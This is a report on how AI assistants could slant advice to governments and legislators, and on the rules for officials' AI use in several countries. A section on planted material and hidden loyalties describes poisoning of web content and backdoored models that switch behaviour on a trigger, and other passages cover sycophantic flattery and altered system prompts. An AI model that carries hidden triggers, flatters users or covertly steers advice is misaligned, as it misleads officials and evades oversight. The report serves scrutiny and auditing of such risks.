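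David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. The model might answer or refuse a borderline political question by chance. America.gov runs on both Gemini and Grok, which may differ on what counts as political. The site also stores some answers for up to two hours, so a user may receive an old one. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads a foundation that evaluates AI systems, agreed that chance could be the explanation but added that the site's restrictions might be steering answers towards what the president wanted.

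A deliberate change is likely, since refusals on several embarrassing subjects appeared within hours of the launch, but the patchy results the next day fit Nesting's explanations better. Both may be true. A deliberate restriction could also be innocent, because a service that helps people renew passports has decent reasons to stay out of politics. Outsiders can't determine what happened without the system prompt and a record of changes to it, and the chatbot told Lotz that it could not share its instructions.

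People noticed because journalists and Democratic politicians were asking a public tool questions they already knew the answers to. A minister's private assistant has no such audience. A refusal is also easy to spot, whereas a new instruction to stress the cost of welfare programmes would produce answers that looked normal.

Two incidents involving Grok are clearer examples of intervention. In May 2025, its account on X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed the system prompt without authorisation, and it started publishing its prompts. When Grok praised Hitler that July, xAI blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had added instructions not to worry about offending the politically correct. The company said the language model itself had not changed. In both cases, a few lines of text altered what a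 widely used assistant told people. The results were so crude that users noticed at once, but a competent manipulator would be more careful.

### Planted material and hidden loyalties

Outsiders can also try to influence an assistant by filling the web with material for it to absorb, as pro-Russian networks have done. They have published huge numbers of articles that few people read, and researchers have found chatbots repeating some of the claims. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and why. A chatbot may repeat a dubious site only because it finds nothing better on an obscure subject, and officials often ask about obscure subjects. If the assistant searches the web, an outsider can influence its answers by getting a page into the search results, without affecting its training.

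A worse possibility is a model built to secretly favour a foreign government, the company's owner or some other hidden party, while otherwise behaving normally. In laboratory experiments, researchers have trained models to switch behaviour when a certain phrase or date appears, and found that ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove the switch. No case of anyone using this technique against a government appears to have become public. Planted material has been observed in practice, though its effect on officials is still unknown.

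### A two-point tilt

Fisher and colleagues produced large shifts, but much smaller ones would still matter to a government. Suppose officials make 1,000 evenly balanced decisions a year, each with a 50% chance of favoring a private contractor over a public body. If a shared assistant raises that chance to 52%, about 20 decisions will come out differently, and nobody will be able to tell which 20, because each was defensible either way.

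An auditor could compare decisions taken with the assistant and decisions taken without it. To be 80% likely to detect a real two-point shift, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm where there is none, she would need this many decisions in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The two products measure how much each group varies by chance, and the 0.02 is the shift. Because the formula squares the shift, detecting a one-point shift would take about 39,000 decisions in each group.

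At 1,000 decisions a year, filling one group would take nearly ten years, and the supplier would replace the model many times in that period. The auditor would also need similar officials who didn't use the assistant, and they are getting hard to find.

Testing the assistant directly is far easier. Törnberg and Schimmel collected 30,990 answers for a single paper, more than the 19,600 this comparison would need in total. A shift in answers can give a warning within days, although Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment showed that it is not the same as a shift in decisions.

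### Why errors stop cancelling out

The use of one model by many offices makes a tilt more serious. Suppose that 100 districts of similar size each estimate the cost of repairing flood damage, and that each estimate is typically 10% too high or too low. If the districts make their mistakes independently, most of these cancel out, and the national total is typically wrong by only 1%. If all of them rely on one assistant that underestimates the price of concrete, the mistakes point the same way. In general:

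typical error of the total = typical error of one office × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of offices and *r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With 100 offices and a correlation of 0.5, the total is typically wrong by about 7%. Adding more offices hardly reduces this error. A finance ministry that checks the total with the same assistant may miss the error.

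Sycophancy complicates this, because a government and an opposition that use the same model may get different answers, each suited to its own politics, as Lee's opponents in South Korea found with Gemini. The two sides' errors would then not all be the same, but the answers would still confirm each side's own mistakes. Both sides would also still share errors on technical matters such as the price of concrete, where a user's politics don't suggest an answer.

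### Human advisers steer too

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), a study using bills from the Romanian Senate, analyses the AI assistant the way economists analyse any agent who works for someone else. The agent knows things the politician does not and may have different aims, and the politician has to choose between agents without knowing which is best. Human advisers pose the same problems, since a lobbyist is paid to steer officials and a senior civil servant can bury an option deep in a long document.

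Lobbyists and human advisers are biased too, which is a good argument against banning AI assistants for bias but a less convincing reason not to worry about it. A minister knows what the farmers' union wants and discounts its figures accordingly, and an environmental group will usually contradict them. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, nearly half of the people with a slanted assistant failed to recognise the slant, and they had no rival source to challenge it. A human adviser also tends to influence only one office, while a popular model can affect hundreds in the same week.

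On the other hand, an assistant is much easier to test than a person. An examiner can ask it the same question 1,000 times, changing only the party or country named. No civil servant would tolerate that, and a lobbyist would quickly guess the purpose. Governments that accept the risk of a shared adviser should at least run such tests.

### What an office can do about it

The easiest precaution is to ask the question from both sides. The minister could ask for the best case for closing the hospital and then, in a new session with stored memory switched off, for the best case against. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) tested something similar on a small Llama 3 model, using trivia questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. The model gave the user's answer 25% of the time, but only 12% of the time when the prompt also contained a different wrong answer.

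Asking opposite questions works less well for choosing evidence. In the number task, 14.1% of people found the rule when they saw sequences picked to contradict their guess, about half the success rate with random sequences. The minister would probably learn more from what happened after every closure in an official register than from six successes followed by six failures. Asking opposite questions also doesn't help if an instruction from the operator slants both answers.

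Consulting several models can help when one product changes, because the change need not affect the others. Disagreement between models is a sign that a question needs a person's attention, but agreement is less informative because models can lean the same way. All six of Törnberg and Schimmel's models leaned left by default, and all eight in the CSIS study were more willing to recommend escalation to the Western powers. A minister who consulted every model in either study would have found their agreement reassuring. Two products may also run on the same underlying model.

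Logs make it possible to investigate a suspect answer afterwards. A useful log would contain the prompt, the answer, the exact model version, the system prompt, any web pages retrieved and any stored notes about the user. With these, an investigator could have established within an hour or so why America.gov stopped answering. A saved conversation without the system prompt and model version isn't enough to explain why the assistant gave the official that answer. Logging doesn't prevent tilted answers, and it creates a detailed record of a government's thinking that foreign spies would want.

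Independent tests are the best way to find a tilt before it does harm. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* recommends that governments routinely test and audit models. Törnberg and Schimmel's results imply that a test with one neutral prompt is not enough, so testers should vary who appears to be asking. They should also test the assistant as the ministry has set it up, with its system prompt and search tool, and repeat the test after each update. An outside body should run these tests, because a government that likes its assistant's slant has little reason to look for it.

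Such tests can show that an assistant advises force for one country and restraint for another in the same situation, but people still have to judge whether the difference is justified. The tests would probably miss a hidden loyalty that appears only on a certain date or after a certain phrase. However, most of the slants discovered so far have been clumsy or accidental, and tests can find those.

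A ministry can't run these tests or keep full logs unless the supplier cooperates, so it needs to settle the terms before it buys. A contract could require notice before any change to the model or the system prompt, and let the ministry stay on a tested version until it has checked the new one. It could also give independent testers access and forbid undisclosed instructions that favour a party, a company or a country. US federal buyers already have to ask suppliers for some documentation about their models. A large government can insist on much more than a town council can, but small buyers could negotiate together.

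Updates also fix security holes and factual errors, so a ministry might reasonably delay them for two weeks of testing, but not for two years. A contract also covers only the tools that the government buys. If a minister finds the approved assistant slow or dull and uses one on her own phone instead, that assistant's supplier has made no commitments to her government.

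## What rules bind ministers and their staff, and who answers for errors?

British ministers and their political advisers may use only AI assistants that their department has approved. The main American rules bind departments and agencies but barely apply to the president. In both countries, the rules mostly cover which tool an official uses and where the data goes, with little on what the official may ask. When invented references were found in two South African policy papers in April 2026, the departments suspended four officials. The minister responsible for the first paper was still in office five months later.

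### United Kingdom: one rule for ministers and officials

In June 2026 an MP asked whether the culture department let ministers, special advisers (political appointees who serve a minister) and officials use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek or Grok in their official duties. In its answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport* (2026), the government said all three groups may use only tools that their own department has approved. They may not use consumer versions of chatbots for official business unless a department has specifically checked and approved them. The approved versions hold departmental data securely and don't use it to train public models.

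The culture department allows a secure version of Gemini for all official duties. The same rule covers a minister asking it to correct a letter and asking it which museum should lose its grant. The department's answer does not require her to label the result.

It is less clear which guidance applies to the way she uses the tool. According to the June answer, all government use of generative AI falls under the AI Playbook, a set of principles and advice for departments. But in March another minister told the House of Lords that a website called the AI Knowledge Hub "supersedes" the Playbook, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The UK Government's own timeline describes the hub as bringing together guidance such as the Playbook, so the March answer was probably just badly worded, but a minister that spring would still have had to work out which guidance to follow.

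The UK Government's AI Playbook suits teams that build or run AI systems better than a minister with a question. One of the principles in *AI Playbook Posters* is to test robustly for drift, bias and hallucinations, which a department can do but a minister between meetings cannot. Older UK Government guidance, from when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, is more relevant to someone typing a prompt. It told civil servants to consider what would happen to the information they entered and what rights they gave away by entering it.

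A civil servant who breaks a department's rules faces ordinary workplace discipline, but ministers answer to the prime minister, who issues and enforces the Ministerial Code. The code requires them to give Parliament accurate information and to correct inadvertent errors as soon as they can. Those who knowingly mislead Parliament should expect to offer their resignation. A minister who repeats a false figure from a chatbot must correct it, but she can keep her job unless she knew it was false. Ministers are also responsible for the conduct of the special advisers they appoint. The June rule might not have applied to Burnham's aide on the train, though, because a speech to a party conference is arguably not official business.

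### United States: departments are covered, the president is not

The American rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the president's executive office that oversees federal agencies. In April 2025 it issued memos M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, on how they buy it. M-26-04, from December 2025, adds political neutrality requirements for the language models agencies buy.

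Whether M-25-21 applies to the White House depends on how it defines "agency." The memo, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), uses the definition in a statute that expressly includes the Executive Office of the President. But the president is not an agency, and his closest aides may not belong to one. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that similar words in the freedom of information law did not cover the president's immediate personal staff, and a court could well read M-25-21 the same way. M-26-04 uses a narrower definition that doesn't mention the Executive Office.

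| Who | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Covered, as a minister | Outside the memos |
| Heads of departments | Covered | Must carry out the memos, and can change their own department's policy |
| Political advisers | Covered | Covered in departments, doubtful in the White House |
| Civil servants | Covered | Covered |

M-25-21 mostly lets each agency decide which assistants staff may use and what they may enter. It gave agencies 270 days to develop a policy on generative AI. The Department of the Interior (2026), for example, advises staff to ask the assistant for its references and to check its answers against independent sources. The independent check matters more, because an assistant can invent references too.

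The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and stop using it if it doesn't comply. A use can count as high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency can't avoid the requirements just by having an official sign each result.

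The agency can also avoid the memo's requirements in other ways. It judges for itself whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision, and its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would interfere with critical operations. The agency must report waivers to OMB and publish summaries of them where the law allows. The memo gives the public no rights, so someone harmed by an agency that ignored it could not sue for a breach of the memo itself.

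Read literally, the rules would count it as high-impact use of AI if a cabinet secretary based a safety decision mainly on a chatbot's answer. But anyone seems unlikely to run a test and an impact assessment for one question, and the yearly inventory of AI uses would probably miss it. Agencies report certain widely used commercial AI only in consolidated form, according to *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026).

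OMB's procurement memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. Every supplier must provide its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, material for users and a way to report biased outputs. Agencies may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, but they don't have to, so an agency can comply fully without knowing what standing instructions its assistant follows.

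The neutrality principle also exempts partisan judgments that the user prompted. This is sensible, since an official may need the best argument for each side. But it also allows sycophancy. A model can flatter a secretary's politics in reply to a leading question without breaking the rule, which covers only what developers intentionally build in.

If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the principles on to its buyers in May. Further contract terms from the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing body, were due to take effect on 19 October. According to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, these terms included changes that some industry groups had asked for. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

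None of this binds national security systems, so the civilian rules don't cover some of the most serious questions an official could ask an assistant. OMB does encourage agencies to apply M-26-04 to those systems where practicable. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a presidential directive in June 2026 told national security agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to protect advanced models from foreign adversaries.

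One American case shows how a senior official can get an exception to a rule that binds most staff. In 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, acting head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, asked for special permission to use ChatGPT soon after he arrived, when most staff in the parent department, Homeland Security, could not open it. He uploaded documents that were not meant for public release, which set off security alerts. Senior officials began an internal review, whose conclusion remains unclear, according to ARY News' *US cyber head triggers security review by using ChatGPT for work*. CISA told MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, that the use was short-term and limited, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. The monitoring detected the uploads, but outsiders can't tell whether he broke a rule, because the permission may have covered what he did.

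### Sweden and South Korea

Swedish ministries use a technical barrier to block ChatGPT and Claude. If the block has no exceptions, it stops ministers from using these tools on their work computers just as it stops clerks, and it works without anyone having to accuse a minister of breaking a rule. Parliament's Committee on the Constitution also examines how ministers handle government business, and it can criticise them but not dismiss them.

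The European Union's AI Act, which applies in Sweden, requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A minister's office that reviews its own press releases would normally qualify for this exemption.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also has labelling duties, but these fall on companies that offer AI products and services. It did not oblige President Lee to say that he had asked Gemini about Cabinet meetings. The country's intelligence service had told public bodies in 2023 to keep non-public information out of chatbots, but his question involved nothing secret. Following both sets of rules would not have prevented the row.

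### South Africa: an AI policy with invented sources

Rules on approved tools don't stop an AI assistant from making up a source. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI errors embarrassed governments. The best-documented case involves a document meant to guide South Africans in using AI responsibly.

On 25 March 2026, South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy from the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies for public comment. The government published it on 10 April. Two weeks later, the organisation Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with the draft. At about the same time, the news site News24 reported that some of the draft's sources did not exist. At least six of the 67 references were fictitious, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source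 of fake references*.

Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them, and he promised "consequence management" for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance (SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026)). The department then suspended two officials without naming them.

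In May the department's leaders had to explain themselves to a parliamentary committee. The director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said the suspended officials had admitted using ChatGPT to edit the document without telling anyone. She traced the references to a document from Chile, which staff had translated from Spanish and used as background. When the committee's chair asked whether the false references in the policy had come from that document, she would not confirm it because the investigation was still going on. It is therefore unclear whether ChatGPT invented the sources during the editing or somebody copied them from elsewhere, but in either case nobody checked them.

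Malatsi told the committee that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference", and accepted that this was his oversight, according to ITWeb, a South African technology site. MPs worried that the two officials might become scapegoats. The document had gone through drafting, review, the minister's office and Cabinet before a journalist looked up the sources. Malatsi conceded that the department had "a systems challenge" as well as a problem with people. It had no way to detect AI use that staff did not declare.

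He also said there was nothing inherently wrong with using AI. Neither he nor Jordan-Dyani treated its use as misconduct, but both objected to the concealment and the lack of checking. The department now plans formal rules on disclosure, validation and accountability, and has appointed seven unpaid outside experts to review the new draft.

The formal correction took longer than the discovery. Cabinet approved the withdrawal only in June (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026), and the official notice followed on 12 June, two days after the public comment period would have ended. The department first aimed to publish a new draft in January 2027. By September, Malatsi was promising to get it to Cabinet by the end of the financial year in March (Schutters, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, 2026). In November, his officials told the committee that they had no mandate to brief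 it on the redraft (Whitehead, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, 2026). This was a poor way to treat the committee, which is supposed to hold them to account for the first draft.

### The Home Affairs white paper

Four days after Malatsi's withdrawal, a second department had the same problem. Cabinet had recently approved a revised white paper, or statement of policy, on citizenship, immigration and refugee protection. News24 checked the paper's reference list and alerted the Department of Home Affairs. It found hallucinations in 102 of the 148 references, according to Briefly News' *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucations* (2026). Some were untraceable. Others had an author, title, date or link that did not match, according to Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026). The figure therefore probably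 includes distorted versions of real works.

The department suspended a chief director that afternoon and said it would suspend a director involved in the drafting on the Monday (McLeod (2026), in *Schreiber suspends home affairs officials over fake AI references*). It apologised, appointed two law firms, and commissioned an independent review of the policy documents it had produced since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. If that review is thorough, it may be the most useful response in either case, because it looks for errors that no journalist has found.

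Home Affairs withdrew only the reference list and kept the policy. Its reason, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1548*, was that the body of the paper did not cite the references. That may well be true, but it is an odd defence, because if no argument depended on any of the 148 works, the list was there to make the paper look researched. Readers would then still not know what evidence the government relied on to change its immigration policy.

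### Asylum summaries in the UK

An error in a person's confidential file is much harder to find than an invented reference in a public policy. Since April 2026 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has given all its asylum caseworkers a tool that summarises interview transcripts. A second tool searches information about claimants' home countries. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

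The digital rights organisation Open Rights Group spent six months investigating AI tools used in asylum decisions, with help from two MPs who questioned ministers. The group's report, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, says the Home Office still does not tell claimants when AI has summarised their case. Its experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. In the earlier pilot, 9% of summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and live spot checks found a higher error rate.

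Suppose the tool produces 10,000 summaries and 9% of them are flawed, though the true rate is probably higher. Experts checking 0.3% would read 30 summaries and find about three of the 900 flawed ones. This sample can give a minister a rough idea of the error rate, but almost every error remains unless the caseworker notices it. The claimant could spot errors most easily because she knows what she said in the interview, but she doesn't know there is an AI summary to check.

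The Home Office says that the tools assist caseworkers and that a person decides every claim. It refused to give Open Rights Group details of staff training, the prompts it uses or its quality testing. The group also found that ministers' letters and replies to information requests contradicted each other on training and testing.

Open Rights Group, which commissioned the legal opinion that the Home Office's approach is probably unlawful, campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so the opinion should be read with some caution. Its claim that the summaries get "no quality assurance" also fits poorly with its own figures on spot checks. But the facts about checking come from ministers' answers and official responses, and the Home Office could easily rebut them by publishing its test results. The department has no plans for an independent audit.

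### When "a human is responsible" means something

Making someone responsible for errors does little good unless they have time to check for them and know the consequences of not checking. The South African drafters seem to have had the time. One person could have checked the AI policy's 67 references in about five and a half hours, at five minutes each. Even a partial check would probably have found a false one. If six of the 67 were false, looking up ten at random had a 64% chance of finding at least one. In the Home Affairs list, where 102 of 148 references were bad, looking up three at random had a 97% chance of finding at least one.

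Asylum caseworkers are in a harder position. The Home Office's pilot estimated the AI summaries saved 23 minutes a case, but a caseworker who checks the summary against the full transcript loses much of that saving. If managers count on the saving when they set targets, they have in effect decided that she won't check, and it would be unfair to blame her alone for a bad summary.

The sanction was less clear in South Africa. One MP, Adil Nchabeleng, asked what guidelines the communications department had on using AI, and the department's promise to formalise its expectations suggests that it had few or none. The suspensions were still defensible, because officials should know not to cite books that don't exist, even without an AI policy. But the duty to disclose ChatGPT use seems to have become a firm rule only after two people got into trouble over it.

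Sanctions are clearest where there is a contract. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 after an academic found invented references in a report it had written for the Australian government. Departments could set equally clear consequences for their own staff. They should punish hiding the use of an assistant more severely than using one, as Malatsi suggested, because staff who expect punishment for using an assistant will stop mentioning it.

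Ministers can't look up every reference, and it would be silly to demand their resignation over a footnote, but they can be expected to know whether anybody checked. Before signing, a minister could ask which official opened the sources and have the name put on file. There would be obvious grounds to discipline an official who lied about it, but the minister is at fault if she never asked.

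## What limits do legislatures set on their own members?

Like governments, legislatures mostly regulate which AI tools people use and what data they enter, and let members decide how much to rely on the answers. Members of the US House of Representatives, for example, may have an AI assistant write most of a bill, as long as a person finishes it. Two proposals from late 2026 would set stricter limits. A New York bill would require legislators to announce when AI had helped write a speech, and a proposed amendment to California's constitution would void any law in which AI had replaced human decision-making. Neither has taken effect, and both would be difficult to enforce.

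### Bills that an assistant helped to write

In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. According to Scottish Legal News' *Brazil*, Councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked the chatbot for a law to stop the water department charging owners to replace stolen meters. Silicon UK's *Brazilian City Passes Law Drafted By ChatGPT* reports that several committees vetted the text and the 36-member council approved it unanimously. It took effect on 23 November, and Rosário revealed its origin six days later.

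The council member deliberately did not tell his colleagues that AI had written his proposal. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023, Associated Press) quotes him as saying that if he had, it "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote". He may have been right, but he was withholding something he expected them to care about. The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, first called the ordinance a dangerous precedent, but soon changed his mind after reading more and concluding that AI-written bills were going to be a trend. That is a reason to prepare for such bills, but it doesn't show that they are harmless.

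ChatGPT also added a policy that Rosário had not asked for, exempting owners from paying their water bills until the city replaced the meter. He liked the idea and left it in, while admitting that it was not his own, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). He did not delegate the decision to ChatGPT, because he chose to keep the exemption and his colleagues could have removed it. But he learned that the first draft was incomplete only when the council's drafting office told him, so he may not have weighed the rest of the bill very carefully either.

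Several American legislators have been open about using AI to draft bills. In 2023, according to NPR, Clyde Vanel, a member of the New York Assembly, disclosed that he had used an AI model to research and draft a bill on tenants' access to their rental agreements, and Ro Khanna, a US representative from California, said ChatGPT had drafted portions of federal legislation. ChatGPT also helped draft Alexander Kolodin's deepfake bill, which became law in Arizona in 2024. Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, said ChatGPT had produced about 70% of what he needed for a bill on AI. He favoured using it to write bills "as long as it's clear", and wanted a watermark on the results.

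Members who voluntarily disclose their use of AI are probably not typical. In summer 2026 the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, filed an amendment to a defence bill with a summary that began with garbled text, a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". A staffer had pasted in the chatbot's reply. "Most staff use it," Luna wrote. This broke no House rule, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

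### Labels and approved tools

The Inter-Parliamentary Union's 2024 guidelines advise parliaments to label documents that AI helped to produce with the name and version of the tool. But the guidelines are not binding, and the study of British ministerial statements and Swedish motions found no declarations of AI use. Labelling also applies only to documents, so it does not cover a legislator who asks an assistant how to vote.

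The administrators of a chamber have more power, because they control its computers. The table shows the position in the US Congress in mid-2026.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Approved assistants | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini |
| Data | No constituents' details or other sensitive material | Official Senate data allowed in approved tools |
| Drafting | AI may help to write a bill but not finalise it | Copilot may help to draft and edit documents |
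| Known cases of formal discipline | None | None |

The list of assistants comes from an interview with Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff (Tews (2026), in *Can Congress Use AI?*). The Senate's position comes from a March 2026 memo, which 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* prints in full. The memo refers staff to the Senate's AI policy for the rules, but that policy isn't public. Neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*, so voters can't easily find out what their representatives may do.

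Both chambers of Congress have loosened their limits. Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation's *Unleashing Efficiency* reports that early House guidance told offices not to share drafts of legislation or speeches with AI tools. In 2023 the Senate allowed chatbots only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. Individual offices can still set stricter limits. *Generative AI Use Policy*, a template for congressional offices, lists unpublished draft legislation among the material to keep out of AI tools. An office that followed it strictly could use an assistant on a bill only after publishing the text, when most of the drafting is over.

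The House's ban on using AI to finalise legislation regulates who makes the last edit rather than how much of the drafting is delegated. A staffer who receives a complete bill from Claude and changes one comma has arguably finalised it herself. The rule also doesn't cover AI's influence at earlier stages. One congressional subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions, both of which can determine what members learn about a subject.

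House staff who break the rules can lose access to the tools, lose their jobs or even go to prison, but the House mostly relies on staff to report themselves or their colleagues. Most of the staff whom the Post interviewed didn't know the rules. One aide had loaded years of contacts and text messages into a personal Claude account to keep track of reporters, and wasn't sure what the rules permitted. The House's version of Copilot enforces one limit automatically by refusing to criticise parties or politicians, but staff who want an attack line can try ChatGPT, which the House has also approved.

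Administrators hold back partly because each member runs their own office. Wilson told Tews that the chambers' technology departments want members to decide how comfortable they are with AI, and that some members have banned it completely. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, lets her staff use AI to streamline work but not to generate final products such as floor speeches. Staff must take training, and her office carries out unannounced checks. Slotkin can enforce this policy because she can dismiss her staff, but the Senate's technology department has no such power over her.

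Slow approval may also weaken the rules, because staff who can't get a useful tool approved have a reason to use it on their own phones. Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, told a House subcommittee that approving a tool often takes more than a year and that some requests get no formal answer. A representative's term is only two years. Wilson has an interest in faster approval, since her foundation submitted a chatbot for new staff in February 2025 and was still waiting that December, but her complaint is plausible.

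Wilson also criticised the Library of Congress, whose research service writes neutral briefings for members. The acting librarian had said that the service could not accept a single hallucination. Wilson replied that no AI system can meet that standard, and that thousands of bills still had no summary after years of tests. The librarian's caution is easy to defend, because members value not having to check the service's work, but it does less good if their staff paste the unsummarised bills into a commercial chatbot instead.

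The chambers are more cautious about tools that can act on a user's behalf. McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices could use chatbots in September 2026 but none of the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate on AI safety. The newsletter Keeping Pace reported that no parliament had formally approved AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, for internal use, but that lobbyists were already using them. The caution is reasonable, because an agent with access to a member's email can do far more damage than a chatbot that writes a bad summary, but it gives lobbyists an advantage over the people they lobby.

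Some parliaments provide tools for particular tasks. *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Wilson, 2025) describes two assistants that Estonia's parliament began developing in late 2023 to help members and staff search its legislative databases and the official gazette. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has a tool that groups the public's comments on a bill, sometimes tens of thousands of them, by argument. Answers drawn from the official gazette are easier to check. Grouping comments is riskier, because a deputy who sees only the groups can't tell when the software has put an unusual comment in the wrong one.

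In Britain, the government's rule on approved tools applies to ministers and their departments, but not to backbench MPs, who belong to no department.

### A New York bill about speeches

Two New York legislators want the law to require disclosure of AI use. Assemblyman Sam Pirozzolo's bill, *Assembly Bill A11684* (New York State Senate, 2026), dates from 2 September 2026, and Senator Stephen Chan introduced the Senate version a week later. Fanning (2026) writes in *Did AI write that speech?* that "countless" members of the legislature use AI to draft floor speeches, but there seems to be no actual count.

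The New York State Senate bill *Compulsory artificial narrative disclosure for official rhetoric (CANDOR) act* (2026) would require any member whose remarks AI drafted "in whole or in part" to state, before speaking, roughly what percentage of the text was AI-generated. She would then have to announce that her words were "not the product of my own organic intellect, independent thought, or cognitive labor". If she failed to do so, she would face an immediate point of order, and her remarks would be permanently marked in the official record with "WARNING: High Probability of Automated Plagiarism; Content Lacks Proven Human Origin."

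The percentage is difficult to calculate, and the bill gives no method. Suppose a member writes 100 words of notes, an assistant expands them into a 500-word speech, and she rewrites half of the sentences. AI's share could be 80%, because the assistant added 400 words, or 50%, because she rewrote half of the sentences, or lower if she counts the ideas in her notes. The bill also requires the same announcement whatever the figure. A member who used AI for 5% of a speech would have to disown the thinking behind all of it, and for most users that statement would be false.

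The penalty has a similar problem, because the bill does not specify who decides whether a member who made no announcement used AI, or on what evidence. A detector can be wrong about a particular speech, and the record would permanently carry a warning about a "high probability" that nobody had to calculate. Any member could also interrupt an opponent by alleging that she had used ChatGPT. The bill does not cover legislation, however. A member could let an assistant choose and write an entire bill, then introduce it without comment. She would have to make the announcement only if AI also helped with her speech.

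Free speech could be another obstacle. In November 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, vetoed a bill that would have required warnings about the accuracy of AI, saying it might violate federal free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The parallel is loose, because legislative chambers already limit how long members speak and what they may call one another, and the US Supreme Court held in 2011 that a legislator's vote is not her own protected speech. But a speech expresses her views in a way that a vote may not, and the law would compel her to describe her own thinking in words she might consider untrue. Courts would be less likely to interfere if each house adopted a plain declaration as a rule of debate than if the legislature put this text into a statute.

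The Senate sent its version to the Rules Committee on 9 September, the last action that FastDemocracy's *S 10692* (2026) records. Unless both houses pass the bill by the end of 2026, when the two-year session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California's proposal to void laws

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, announced that she would introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026. It would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making when the legislature makes laws, and would invalidate any law made in breach of this. Krell told NPR that members could still use AI for research and to compare or summarise laws, and that she did not want to ban its use in drafting altogether. The amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses and then of voters, who will probably not vote on it before the next regular statewide elections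 in 2028.

This comes much closer to the real objection than the New York bill does, because it concerns who made the decision. We can check how well it works using three hypothetical bills, each requiring landlords to test tap water for lead.

Suppose a member writes a bill herself and has an assistant polish it, which the amendment presumably allows. If the assistant changes "must" to "should" in "landlords must arrange a yearly test" and nobody notices, the resulting law contains advice instead of a duty, though no person decided that. AI clearly would not have replaced the legislature, but a court would need some way to distinguish an unnoticed error from a decision.

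In another, the member enters one sentence and the assistant writes the whole bill, including an exemption for buildings with fewer than four flats. A committee hears from tenants and landlords, argues about the exemption and keeps it. People have made this decision, much as they did in Porto Alegre, and the law should stand. It is less clear what should happen if the committee spends three hours debating lead and never mentions the exemption. The members chose to require tests, but in practice the assistant chose whom to exempt. As Krell described it, the amendment would void the law, and Krell did not suggest that a court could remove one clause and keep the rest.

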